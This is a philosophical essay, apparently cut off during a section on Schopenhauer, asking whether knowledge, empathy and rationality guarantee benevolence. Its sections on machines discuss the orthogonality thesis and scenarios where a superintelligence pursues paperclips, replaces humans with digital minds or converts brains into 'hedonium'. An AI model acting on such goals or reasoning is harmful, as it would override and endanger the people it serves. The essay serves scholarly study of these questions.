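# Would a Well-Informed, Empathic and Rational Mind Have to Be Benevolent?

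## The claim and the terms it depends on

Philosophers since Socrates have argued that people do wrong because they do not know or understand something. The fullest version of this claim is that a mind that had accurate information, felt what others feel and reasoned reliably would have to be benevolent. It would want others to fare well for their own sake, and it would act on that wish. Cruelty and neglect would always come from ignorance, error or indifference. This is a question in moral philosophy, but psychologists have studied parts of it in people. In this century, writers on artificial intelligence have also argued over it, because some of them expect machines that know and reason far better than any human being.

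Some philosophers hold that reason and knowledge are enough to make a mind benevolent. Others rely mainly on empathy, and think that a mind that fully shared the feelings of others could not bring itself to harm them. A third group holds that a mind could be rational, well informed and empathic and still be cruel or indifferent.

### The argument in steps

Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

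1. Accurate information shows a mind what its acts do to others, including how those others feel.
2. Empathy makes this good and harm register with the mind, so that another's pain is no longer a neutral fact to it.
3. Reliable reasoning turns what has registered into a decision: the mind weighs the good and harm it knows of and picks the act that does best by them.
4. So the mind wants others to fare well for their own sake, and acts accordingly.

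Most people accept step 1 but disagree about how much it achieves: whether better knowledge improves conduct, and whether someone who knows that an act is evil can still choose it. Step 2 is more open to objection. Critics say that a mind can know or even feel another's pain without caring about it, and others add that caring about the person in view does not amount to benevolence towards the many who are out of sight. Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume object to step 3, arguing that reasoning can only identify means to an end, not set the end, so a reliable reasoner with a cruel aim is merely better at cruelty. A separate worry about step 3 is that reasoning may not yield a single answer when every option does harm.

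The argument depends heavily on what "register" means. A victim's pain registers very strongly with a sadist, but as a source of pleasure. The argument therefore works only if a mind that notices another's pain also sees it as something to prevent.

The philosopher David Pearce tries to establish this by merging steps 1 and 2. *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) argues that what a pain feels like is an objective feature of the world, so a mind with only the formal facts about it is missing information. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel on their own bodies a touch they see on someone else's. He thinks nobody could wantonly hurt someone whose pain they felt as their own. *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) had made the point partly one of definition, because a mind that does not understand that there are other subjects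 of experience is ignorant, and a superintelligence by definition is not. But definitions can support only a limited conclusion. Pearce himself grants that a powerful, unfeeling machine might remake the world with no insight into what it is doing, and denies only that it would count as a full-spectrum superintelligence.

### What "empathy" can mean

Suppose a swindler phones a retired teacher every evening for a month. He can tell when she begins to doubt him, and he knows that she is lonely and will be too ashamed to tell her daughter about the money. This is cognitive empathy, accurate knowledge of what another being thinks and feels, and it helps him rob her. If her dread when the bank's letter arrives makes him feel dread too, he also has affective empathy, a feeling that matches hers because she has it. He may still treat his dread as a nuisance and carry on. If he had compassion, he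 would be concerned about her suffering and want to relieve it. He would then find it hard to continue the fraud, though he might still do so out of greed.

Pearce states the sceptic's case: "Sociopaths know that their victims suffer. They just don't care." He replies that sociopaths do not fully know this.

Everyday English uses "empathy" for all three conditions, and scholars also use the word in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy describes some conceptual confusion and a multiplicity of definitions. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson lists eight phenomena called empathy, including knowing another's thoughts and feelings, coming to feel as the other feels, imagining oneself in the other's place, and feeling *for* someone who suffers, which he calls empathic concern. One definition, which goes back to Batson and appears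 on the web page *empathic concern*, describes empathic concern as a desire to alleviate another's distress.

If empathy is defined to include a wish to relieve distress, step 2 already contains much of the conclusion. It is trivially true that a mind that wants to relieve suffering, knows where the suffering is and reasons well about it will want to relieve suffering. The definition doesn't establish the whole claim, since the wish need not extend to everyone or outweigh other wishes. For the claim to be informative, "empathy" has to mean knowing and sharing feelings, leaving open whether these bring concern with them. "Reliable reasoning" can be defined in a way that creates the same problem. Everyone agrees that it covers drawing conclusions that the evidence supports and choosing means that fit one's ends. If it also covers choosing the right ends, which is disputed, a reliable reasoner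 is good by definition.

### How strong is "necessarily"?

The claim that a well-informed, empathic and rational mind must be benevolent may mean that no possible mind could meet those conditions and lack benevolence. One coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute this. This reading also conflicts most directly with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A weaker reading restricts the claim to minds built like ours. Imaginary aliens don't count against it, so refuting it takes a human being who knows, feels and reasons well and is still wicked. The weakest reading is that information, empathy and good reasoning tend to make minds kinder. Refuting this takes statistics, because a tendency allows for individual villains.

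Writers easily shift from one of these readings to another. When Pearce's essay appeared online, a reader named G Gordon Worley III objected that it assumes a mind that models others as human beings do, with the same machinery they use to model themselves. A mind built differently might predict our feelings without having any of its own. If he is right, Pearce's argument does not hold for every possible mind, but it may still hold for minds like ours.

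The philosopher Leonard Dung gives an example of evidence that could support at most a tendency. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, he repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Dung cites this to explain the appeal of a view he goes on to reject. The observation is weak evidence even for a tendency. Many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish, and the regime was driving Jews out of their posts, so they didn't need exceptional intellects to see what was wrong with it.

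### Benevolence and moral motivation

Benevolence may be partial, reaching only one's family, nation or species, or impartial, reaching everyone whose life can go well or badly. Pearce firmly favours the impartial kind. His slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* contrast a human-friendly superintelligence, which would lock in a bias towards our species, with a sentience-friendly one. In the 2019 essay he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating humans to exist in their present form, so on his view impartial benevolence may not bring the outcome its human supporters hope for.

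Treating others well only because it serves some other goal is not benevolence in either sense. *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012), an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, makes this point about machines. Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so an agent may treat others well without valuing their welfare for its own sake.

Three theories from moral philosophy come up throughout the debate. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If realists are right, there are moral facts for a well-informed mind to learn, but whether it would care about them is a separate question.

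Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right thereby has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this and point to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who makes moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them.

The Humean theory of motivation holds that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. For example, a man who believes that an antibiotic will cure his infection won't take it unless he wants to be cured. Opponents such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell hold that a moral belief can motivate someone without any prior desire.

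Internalism and the Humean theory are hard to combine with the idea, which realists ordinarily accept, that moral judgements are beliefs. If belief never motivates anyone by itself, it is unclear how a moral belief could always come with motivation. Externalists reject internalism. Others reject the Humean theory, and Finlay (2012) reports in *Metaethics* that some of them treat moral judgements as a third kind of mental state with features of both belief and desire. Anyone who thinks that knowledge and reasoning suffice for benevolence must also reject the Humean theory, or else show that every sufficiently informed mind already has the right desires. Brain research has not settled the matter. May (2012) argues in *Moral judgment and motivation* that it shows at most that a desire precedes normal action, which many anti-Humeans accept, and that researchers still need to test whether the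 desire must also precede the moral belief.

Even if internalism were true, it would not be enough to establish the claim. Internalism allows for someone who judges theft wrong, feels faintly reluctant and steals anyway. A mind that could not fail to act well would need a much stronger motivation to do good, or no strong desires against it. J. L. Mackie, a twentieth-century critic of moral realism, attributed to Plato the stronger idea that anyone who really grasps the good pursues it over every contrary inclination. Contemporary philosophers uniformly reject this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation.

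### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people outside philosophy seem to expect intelligence and good motives to go together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered experiments with nearly 4,000 participants in the United Kingdom. In the main studies, participants read about either a man or a machine. Some read that the agent's intelligence was very low or extremely high. Others rated the agent before and after a breakthrough that raised its intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants rated both the man and the machine as more moral when they were described as more intelligent.

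Participants might have meant only that a smarter agent understands moral rules better. To test this, Myers and Everett defined intelligence for them as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these are, and asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) and moral motivation (avoiding harm, helping, being fair). Participants attributed more of both to the more intelligent agent, with a larger increase for competence. In one experiment, greater intelligence raised the machine's perceived motivation about twice as much as the man's, with standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56. Myers and Everett found no such difference in another experiment, where they asked participants directly how much change they expected. The findings on danger were mixed. Participants in one experiment thought the smarter machine slightly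 less dangerous, though the evidence for this was weak. In the last experiment, they expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Answers to such questions are evidence about people's intuitions, which could be right by luck. Myers and Everett accept that more capable current systems tend to match human moral judgements better, but they credit this largely to deliberate safety training. If so, people who infer good motives from intelligence alone would misjudge a capable machine that had not had this training.

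### Evil, malice and indifference

In its broad sense, "evil" covers anything bad, from hurricanes and toothaches to white lies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* explains. In its narrow sense, it is a term of condemnation for the morally worst acts and people.

Philosophers disagree about what separates evil in the narrow sense from ordinary wrongdoing. Luke Russell thinks the difference is one of degree, so that an evil act is a very wrongful act, while Hillel Steiner thinks evil acts differ in kind because the wrongdoer takes pleasure in them. Pleasure seems neither necessary nor sufficient, since a killer who tortures without enjoying it still seems evil and someone who enjoys telling a white lie does not. *The Concept of Evil* also reports Todd Calder's suggestion that an evildoer intends the victim to suffer significant harm, whereas people can cheat,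 lie or take wrongful risks without intending this. Claudia Card officially leaves motives out and defines evils as intolerable harms that inexcusable wrongs produce and that the wrongdoer could reasonably foresee.

Malice is the wish that someone else suffer or be harmed. Indifference is a lack of any concern about whether that happens. Eve Garrard's theory of evil centres on something like indifference. On her view, a man who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean does evil if he sees the child's need as no reason at all to help. Critics find this too narrow, because a man who felt a slight urge to help but still put his clothes first would seem to do evil too. Hannah Arendt described something different in Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi camps. She found no monstrous motives in him and attributed his crimes to thoughtlessness, which she distinguished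 from stupidity.

If all evil were indifference or thoughtlessness, steps 1 and 2 of the argument would look promising, because they supply what indifferent or thoughtless people lack. Malice is harder for the argument to deal with. An old theory, which Augustine took from the Neoplatonists, holds that evil is only ever an absence of good, and the idea that evil comes from ignorance, error or indifference resembles it. The standard objection is the sadistic torturer, who lacks kindness but also desires her victim's suffering, and that desire is more than an absence of good. Better information about the suffering might only give her more to enjoy. Defenders of the guise of the good, the thesis that whoever acts intentionally sees something good in the act, would reply that she too pursues something she mistakenly takes to be good.

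### Good over evil, or one evil over another

All this assumes that a good act is available and that the only issue is whether the mind will recognize it and want to do it, but in many decisions every option does some harm or wrong. The best choice is then the lesser evil, using "evil" in the broad sense that covers any harm or wrong. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will do badly by somebody whatever she does, and so will a government that must either fight a war or abandon an ally. A perfectly benevolent mind would face such choices too, since knowing both patients better and feeling more for them would not make it possible to treat both. There may always be a correct answer that better reasoning would find. But if some harms have no common measure, two equally informed, empathic and rational minds could choose differently without either making a mistake. So we also have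 to ask whether choosing good over evil is a matter of reasoning well, or whether we mostly choose among evils.

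## The view that reason and knowledge are enough

Rationalists about morality think that a mind could become benevolent without empathy. It would need to know the facts, including that other beings suffer, and to work out correctly what those facts give it reason to do. Socrates held an early version of this view, but modern rationalists also have to show, against Hume, that reasoning can set ends and that the good of others is one of them.

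### Nagel on pain and reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel starts from prudence, people's concern for their own futures. A woman who will be in Italy in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian then, and most of us think this gives her a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't feel like it. Nagel explains this by saying that she regards the present as one moment among others that are equally real, so a reason she will have in six weeks already matters to what she should do today. If she ignored it, she would be acting as though only the present were real.

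He then makes the same argument about persons instead of times. Suppose a man on a crowded train is standing on her foot. She has a reason to want the pain to stop. She also thinks he has a reason to move, and if he notices and stays where he is, she will resent it as well as dislike it. She can describe the scene from outside, as one in which a certain person's foot hurts, and this description leaves out only which passenger she is. If the pain was a reason for action before she left that out, it should still be one afterwards. It is then a reason for anyone who can relieve it, including the man.

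Nagel formally distinguishes subjective from objective reasons. A reason corresponds to a condition R such that, for any person p and event A, if A meets R, then p has some reason to bring A about. The reason is subjective if the condition mentions p. For example, "A would relieve p's pain" gives each person a reason to relieve only their own pain. The reason is objective if the condition does not mention p, as with "A would relieve someone's pain", which gives everyone a reason to relieve anyone's pain. Nagel argues that every subjective reason must be backed by an objective one. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard restates the central idea as the claim that if something is good for me, I must regard it as good absolutely, because I am one person among others who are equally real.

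If the argument works, it yields benevolence in the full sense. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, Nagel defines pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's action, simply because that interest in itself gives the other a reason to act. The person acting doesn't have to feel sympathy first.

An egoist may answer that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain and nobody else's. This principle is general, and an egoist can hold it while accepting that other people's pain is real. Nagel replies that the egoist cannot fully accept it from the outside. When the woman on the train thinks "I have a reason to get my foot free", the thought moves her to want it free. If she made the same judgement about the same person without knowing that the person was herself, the egoist's principle would give her no reason to want anything. Nagel regards this gap as a practical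 form of solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only one. Thomas argues in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* that a sceptic who refuses to let moral considerations move him implicitly treats himself as the only conscious being in the world.

This reply assumes that a judgement made from the outside must carry the same motivation as one made from the inside. The egoist can say that she shares all of Nagel's beliefs about other people's pain, but that wanting it to stop is separate from those beliefs. Nagel later retreated from the argument, which is why Thomas describes it as abandoned in his subtitle. Nagel still thought that anyone has a reason to want a bad headache to stop, whoever has it, but he accepted that a man's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro may give other people no reason to want him to succeed. His claim about pain, the case that matters most for benevolence, therefore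 no longer rests on a proof that all reasons are objective. It rests on the badness of pain itself, and an egoist can accept that pain is bad while holding that it is bad only for the sufferer.

### The Kantian argument from universal principles

Kant looked instead at the principles on which agents act. In his view, anyone who acts for a reason follows a principle, and a rational agent cannot make an arbitrary exception for herself, so she must be able to will that everyone follow her principle. A comfortable man might have the principle of never helping people in need. A world in which everyone followed it is possible, but he has aims of his own, and some day he may need help to achieve them. He cannot consistently will that he achieve his aims and also that nobody ever give him the help he needs to do so. So he has to drop the principle and let other people's needs count for something.

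Kant's argument that no one can consistently will universal indifference assumes that everyone may need help. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) imagined a man so independent that he would rather endure any hardship than accept aid. Such a man could will universal indifference without contradicting himself, and perhaps so could a mind powerful enough never to need anyone.

Korsgaard has defended another Kantian argument, which does not depend on needing help. Someone who pursues an end treats it as worth pursuing, and Korsgaard holds that it is worth pursuing because a rational being has chosen it. So the person already values their own capacity to choose. Since others have the same capacity, consistency requires valuing other people's too.

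The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected by imagining a Caligula who is thoroughly coherent and wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes this objection seriously enough not to rest his own case on Kant. Caligula need not make an exception for himself, because he can count his own suffering towards the total. If he is possible, consistency rules out favouritism but leaves open whether the impartial agent helps everyone or harms everyone. Korsgaard would have to show that he contradicts himself, perhaps by relying on the value of his own choices while overriding other people's. Gibbard's point is that Caligula may simply want suffering, without thinking his choices have any value of that kind.

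### Sidgwick's axiom and its rival

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought we can know directly by reason that benevolence is right, much as we know that a mathematical axiom is true. He started from the claim that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual matters no more than the equal good of any other. He also held that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at part of it. He concluded that each of us ought to regard the good of anyone else as much as our own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder for us to bring about. Sidgwick applied this to every being capable of pleasure and pain, and thought it would be arbitrary to stop at human beings.

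The axiom avoids the problem with Caligula, since it tells an impartial agent to promote good. But Sidgwick accepted a principle only if its terms were clear, it still seemed self-evident after careful reflection, it didn't conflict with other accepted principles, and other people generally agreed with it. A second principle seemed to him as evident as benevolence, that it is rational for a person to put their own greatest happiness first. The distinction between one individual and another seemed to him real and fundamental, and he could not see how to prove that it should make no difference to what a person ultimately aims at.

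The two principles conflict whenever someone would have to sacrifice her own happiness for the greater happiness of others. By Sidgwick's own standards, the conflict shows that there is an error somewhere, but he could not find it. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason. If the problem has no solution, reason permits benevolence but does not require it. A mind could then have all the facts, reason perfectly and care only about itself, and nobody could show that it had made a mistake.

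### Can evolution break the tie?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) claim in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that the theory of evolution resolves the dualism in favour of impartiality. Philosophers more often use evolution to cast doubt on morality altogether. Sharon Street, for example, argues that natural selection has shaped our evaluative attitudes. As Hauskeller (2015) explains in a discussion of her argument, we have no reason to think it favoured creatures who could detect objective moral truth, so if our values do match that truth, the match seems to be a coincidence.

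De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this undermines a good deal of ordinary morality. If beliefs about incest or group loyalty would have helped our ancestors to leave descendants whether or not they were true, the fact that they seem true to us is poor evidence for them. Impartial benevolence is different, because selection favours creatures who look after themselves, their relatives and those who return favours, and giving a stranger's good the same weight as one's own has no obvious evolutionary advantage. So the belief in impartial benevolence needs another explanation, and they propose that we reached it through reason. A general ability to reason helped our ancestors to survive, but it also lets people discover truths that are of no use for survival, such as those of higher mathematics.

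They then apply the argument to egoism, Sidgwick's second principle. Natural selection would have made self-interest seem compelling even if it had no special rational authority. If its appeal is no evidence for or against its truth, egoism loses its support and benevolence has no rival. A review of their book *The Point of View of the Universe* describes this as their most significant revision of Sidgwick.

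Roger Crisp (2025), in an article deliberately given the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that natural selection would not favour pure egoism either. It would favour creatures with some bias towards themselves and their kin, which is very different from the principle that my own good is the only thing I have reason to pursue. An egoist might also say that a useful belief can still be true. Skill with numbers helps people survive, and this doesn't make anyone doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence that different traditions have converged on benevolence. Crisp answers that most of what these traditions recommend is tied to roles and reciprocity, quite unlike the utilitarian principle, and that many of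 them also treat some self-love as reasonable.

Other critics turn the debunking argument against benevolence itself. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is as vulnerable to it as rational prudence. Evolution can easily explain the belief that suffering is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury would have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, it seems to discredit this one too, and a benevolent mind would then have no reason to relieve suffering. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that we know directly, from having pain, that it is bad. But an egoist could then claim equally direct knowledge that her own pain matters specially to her.

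Despite his objections, Crisp has moved some way towards their conclusion. He compares a planet where rational beings throw away value for no reason with one where they are entirely unselfish, giving up their own good for others and attaching no importance to which person is which. He now finds the first planet's inhabitants harder to regard as rational than the second's. He finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness rather than less. This principle is weaker than Sidgwick's axiom, and it leaves room for rights or special ties to outweigh that reason. He also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally competent colleagues should suspend judgement, on this matter as on others.

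### Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different argument against Hume's view, using an example of an end that seems irrational although it rests on no mistake. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, which he never cares about. The man would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. He also knows that "Tuesday" is only a calendar label. Parfit stipulates that the man has no further reason for this preference.

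More information won't help him, since he has it all, and neither will advice on how to get what he wants. If he is still irrational, then some ends are irrational in themselves, and Hume was wrong to exempt ends from criticism. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, might then be irrational in the same way.

Petersen quotes Bostrom's reply that Parfit's man could be extremely good at achieving his ends, and to that extent very intelligent, while lacking some sensitivity to objective reasons that a *fully* rational agent would need. One can therefore accept everything Parfit says and still accept the orthogonality thesis, provided that "intelligence" means skill in choosing means. Street goes further and denies that the man has to be irrational at all. Petersen thinks Bostrom cannot separate means from ends so neatly, because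 the man knows he will want to cancel the operation when Tuesday arrives, and an agent who must scheme against himself in advance is not planning well.

Even if the man is irrational, the example is about how someone treats his own future. To extend it to benevolence, one has to show that ignoring other people's pain is arbitrary in the same way as ignoring one's own pain on Tuesdays. The egoist would say that the difference between me and you is nothing like the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday, because a greater benefit to me on Wednesday compensates me for a sacrifice I make now, but a benefit to you does not.

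Parfit answered by questioning what the difference between me and you amounts to. He held that no soul or further fact makes someone the same person over a lifetime. There are only links of memory, intention and character, which come in degrees. If so, the boundary between people is less deep than it seems and gives less support to egoism. Crisp replies that an egoist could accept all this and still want the particular series of experiences that make up her life to go as well as possible. He thinks egoism is in more trouble if there is no lasting self at all, as some Buddhists hold, because it is then hard to say whose good the egoist should promote, while it still makes sense to think that a world with more well-being is better.

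### If the reasoner is a machine

None of these arguments has a premise about human nature, so if they are sound, they should apply to any rational agent. The philosopher David Chalmers drew this consequence for machines in 2010. He argued that if Kant is right that a fully rational system would also be fully moral, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then machines that design ever more intelligent successors would set off a "morality explosion" along with the intelligence explosion. In that case, we could presumably expect the results to be benign.

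Chalmers does not claim that this would happen. He leans toward Hume, and he points out that intelligence might increase without Kant's kind of rationality, because Kant may have built morality into it. But he is not certain, and he notes that engineers who assume a machine's goals will stay separate from its reasoning are assuming a particular design. Some machines might have that design, but it isn't obvious that all must, or that human beings do.

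Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that Kant is right. He starts by noting that interesting goals are very hard to specify. A programmer who wants a machine to make as many paperclips as possible would have to say whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether anything counts as a paperclip once there is no paper left to clip. No list could cover every case, so the machine must learn what its goal is. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn human values this way, and his proposals for making a machine safe rely on it.

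But learning a final goal seems impossible. If the machine changes its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard looks like its real goal. If it changes the goal with no standard in mind, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes coherence as the standard, meaning that a mind's goals and its beliefs about the world should fit together. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. People often reason this way, for example when they work out what they want from a career.

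Petersen gets from coherence to ethics by starting from the fact that software can be copied and split. A machine planning ahead has to count on its successors to carry out its aims, and it will find no sharp line between a future version of itself and a separate descendant with the same purpose. It will also see its designers as predecessors in the same chain of purposes, so their intentions help to settle what its own goal is. It can guess that people wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and therefore wanted usable ones. If the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the machine will see that she too belongs to a wider network of people with goals. It will eventually try to make all these goals fit together as well as possible, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

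He put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also accepted that the argument fails for a machine with a goal simple enough to write down exactly, such as making objects of one precise shape and alloy. The argument has other gaps. A machine can use its designers' intentions as evidence of what they wanted without adopting those intentions. The lack of a sharp boundary between two sets of goals doesn't show that both deserve equal weight, just as the lack of one between day and night doesn't make noon and midnight equally bright. Developers now give language models most of their dispositions by training rather than by writing them out, but training adjusts the model from outside, so the model may acquire goals without ever reasoning about which goals to have.

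### What would have to be true

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a machine able to reason better than we do in every domain would also reason better about ethics, and would therefore drop a goal like making paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) responds by setting out what a rationalist about machines has to assume.

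Häggström doubts this because the machine needs some criterion for judging whether another goal would be better than the one it has. While it is still deliberating, its goal is paperclips, so it will ask which choice leads to more of them, and usually the answer will be to keep the goal. It might understand perfectly well that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and not care. But he concedes that this reasoning would fail if three conditions all held:

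1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that has learned it is compelled to act on it.

He calls these conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order. His names for the second and third are misleading. He calls the second "cognitivism", but philosophers use that word for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Someone can hold that view and still think that no one can ever discover the moral truth. He calls the third "internalism", but it demands much more than motivational internalism does. A machine that felt slightly reluctant to make paperclips but kept making them would satisfy motivational internalism and fail Häggström's third condition.

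He is sceptical that all three hold but does not claim to have refuted them. He admits that his own argument is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a very intelligent machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which the three conditions would rule out. If a machine's goals change as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could end up with almost any goals, while the three conditions imply that it would always end up with the same ones. One position in between is that there may be a few stable sets of goals, and the machine's starting goals would determine which one it reached.

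Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also lists three premises. His first combines Häggström's first two by saying that moral claims can be true or false and that reason can discover which are true. His second, which Häggström does not list, is that the moral truth would be good for humans if machines applied it. His third, that machines which know about morality will base their decisions on it, is close to Häggström's third. He thinks it would be folly to stake the future of humanity on all three.

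The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful. In *Against Coercion*, she compares moral truth with mathematics. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly will agree about it, and if there are moral truths of the same kind, she sees a decent chance that humans and machines will come to agree about morality too. Her own proposal, a social contract between humans and machines, doesn't depend on this, but she says that if moral realism is true, a machine that is a genuine moral agent will align with the objective values whatever its designers want. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that being free means being able to do wrong, and that recognizing an obligation is different from being bound to fulfil it. If she is right about freedom, a machine could find the moral truth and disregard it. The comparison with mathematics supports Häggström's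 second condition but not his third, since proving a theorem doesn't commit anyone to doing anything.

The third condition is the most doubtful of the three. Rationalists often defend it by saying that a person who knows what she has most reason to do but doesn't do it is weak-willed, and that weakness of will is a failure of rationality, so a perfectly rational mind would be free of it. Evidence about humans, such as studies of whether professional ethicists behave better than other people, can't refute this, because no human is perfectly rational. But this defense protects the claim by building responsiveness to moral reasons into the definition of "rational". It leaves open whether a mind that is merely very good at finding things out and achieving its aims would respond to moral reasons, and the three conditions do not follow from that kind of intelligence.

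### Would the moral truth be benevolent?

Even if all three conditions hold, whether a mind that followed the moral truth would be kind to anyone depends on what the moral truth is. Hendrycks considers three theories. If a machine concluded that it ought to maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings, it might decide that humans take up too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds. A Kantian machine would refuse to lie to people or kill them but might not care how well their lives went. This is a little unfair to Kant, whose argument about helping was meant to establish a duty to care about that. On John Rawls's theory, the right rules are those that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. These rules would protect the worst off, but the machine might leave humans out of the agreement, much as people leave out cows.

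Häggström recalls that Bostrom took the utilitarian case further, with the idea that if only pleasure matters, a machine that followed the moral truth would turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per unit of mass. It would convert human brains too, because they produce pleasure very inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise if we could still choose the machine's values, in which we would give up almost the whole accessible universe to hedonium and keep the Milky Way for ourselves.

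Rationalists can reply that these are worries about what is good for humans, and benevolence doesn't have to favour humans. A mind that replaced us with far happier beings might be as impartial as Sidgwick asked, and some utilitarians would accept that if this were best, we would have no moral complaint. Others will find it strange to call a mind benevolent towards people it kills to make room for happier successors, since it hardly seems to want those people to fare well. A rationalist who agrees can say that the utilitarian theory is false, or that rights outweigh it, as Crisp's weaker principle allows. But then whether a rational, well-informed mind would be benevolent depends on which moral theory is true, and philosophers have not settled that.

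Nagel and Sidgwick can reply differently to the worry that the moral truth might be indifferent to us, because they argue for particular moral truths. Nagel argues that another person's pain is a reason to stop it, and Sidgwick that another's good counts as much as one's own. If either argument works, the moral truth includes concern for others. The worry applies with much more force to arguments such as Sekatskaya's, which are meant to establish only that rational agents would converge on the moral truth, not what that truth is.

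*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a philosophical essay on Oxford University Press's blog, describes how badly convergence might go for us. Even a Humean agrees that knowledge helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligent mind will try to understand the universe. It might find a God or a cosmic purpose, and this might change what it wants. That purpose might have nothing to do with human beings, though we tend to assume it would include us. The essay adds that we could bring this about by trying to make machines kind. A machine can be reliably friendly to creatures like us only if it understands from the inside what it is like to be in distress or to have one's hopes thwarted, and a machine that understands this must be a rational agent. If Kant is right, the same rationality could lead it to values on which we don't matter.

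## The view that complete empathy is enough

Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so he traced kindness to sympathy, by which he meant the way feelings pass from one person to another. Some later writers go much further and claim that a mind that felt everything others feel could not be cruel or neglectful. David Pearce has argued this in detail.

### Sympathy in Hume and Smith

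In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume explained how sympathy works. Suppose a woman sees her brother wince and hears him groan. From these signs she forms an idea of his pain. Ideas are normally fainter than feelings, but she is always vividly aware of herself, and some of this vividness spreads to her ideas about people who resemble her or are close to her. If enough vividness spreads, the idea turns into a pain of her own. Hume compared people to strings tuned to the same pitch, where the movement of one makes the others move.

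This kind of sympathy favours relatives, neighbours and people like oneself. Hume thought that we correct for this bias in our moral judgements, though our feelings often don't change to match. He also saw that another's misery can please us by making us notice our own good fortune. A man safe on shore may enjoy thinking about sailors in a storm. But if the wind drives the ship so close that he can see the terror in their faces and hear their cries, Hume says, nobody's heart is savage enough to enjoy it. In this example, malice is possible while the idea of suffering is faint but disappears when the idea becomes vivid, as a believer in complete empathy would expect. But Hume was too generous to spectators, since people in his own day paid for good seats at public hangings.

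His friend Adam Smith thought that feelings do not pass from one person to another. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that we could never learn through our senses what a man on the rack is going through. We have to imagine being in his place, and what we feel depends on how we see his situation. This is why we can blush for a rude person who feels no embarrassment, or pity the dead, who feel nothing.

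Smith also doubted that sympathy reaches far enough. If an earthquake swallowed up all of China, he wrote, a humane European would say some sad things and sleep soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would still refuse to let a hundred million strangers die to save the finger. Smith thought reason and conscience would hold him back, because his benevolent feelings were much too weak to do it.

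### Schopenhauer on compassion

Arthur Schopenhauer's *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) traces human action to egoism, which seeks one's own good, malice, which seeks another's harm, and compassion, which seeks another's good. He thought only compassion gives an act moral worth. But he found it puzzling that another's suffering moves a compassionate person as directly as her own would. An earlier writer had suggested that she briefly imagines the pain is hers. Schopenhauer disagreed because she knows the whole time that the other person is the one in pain.

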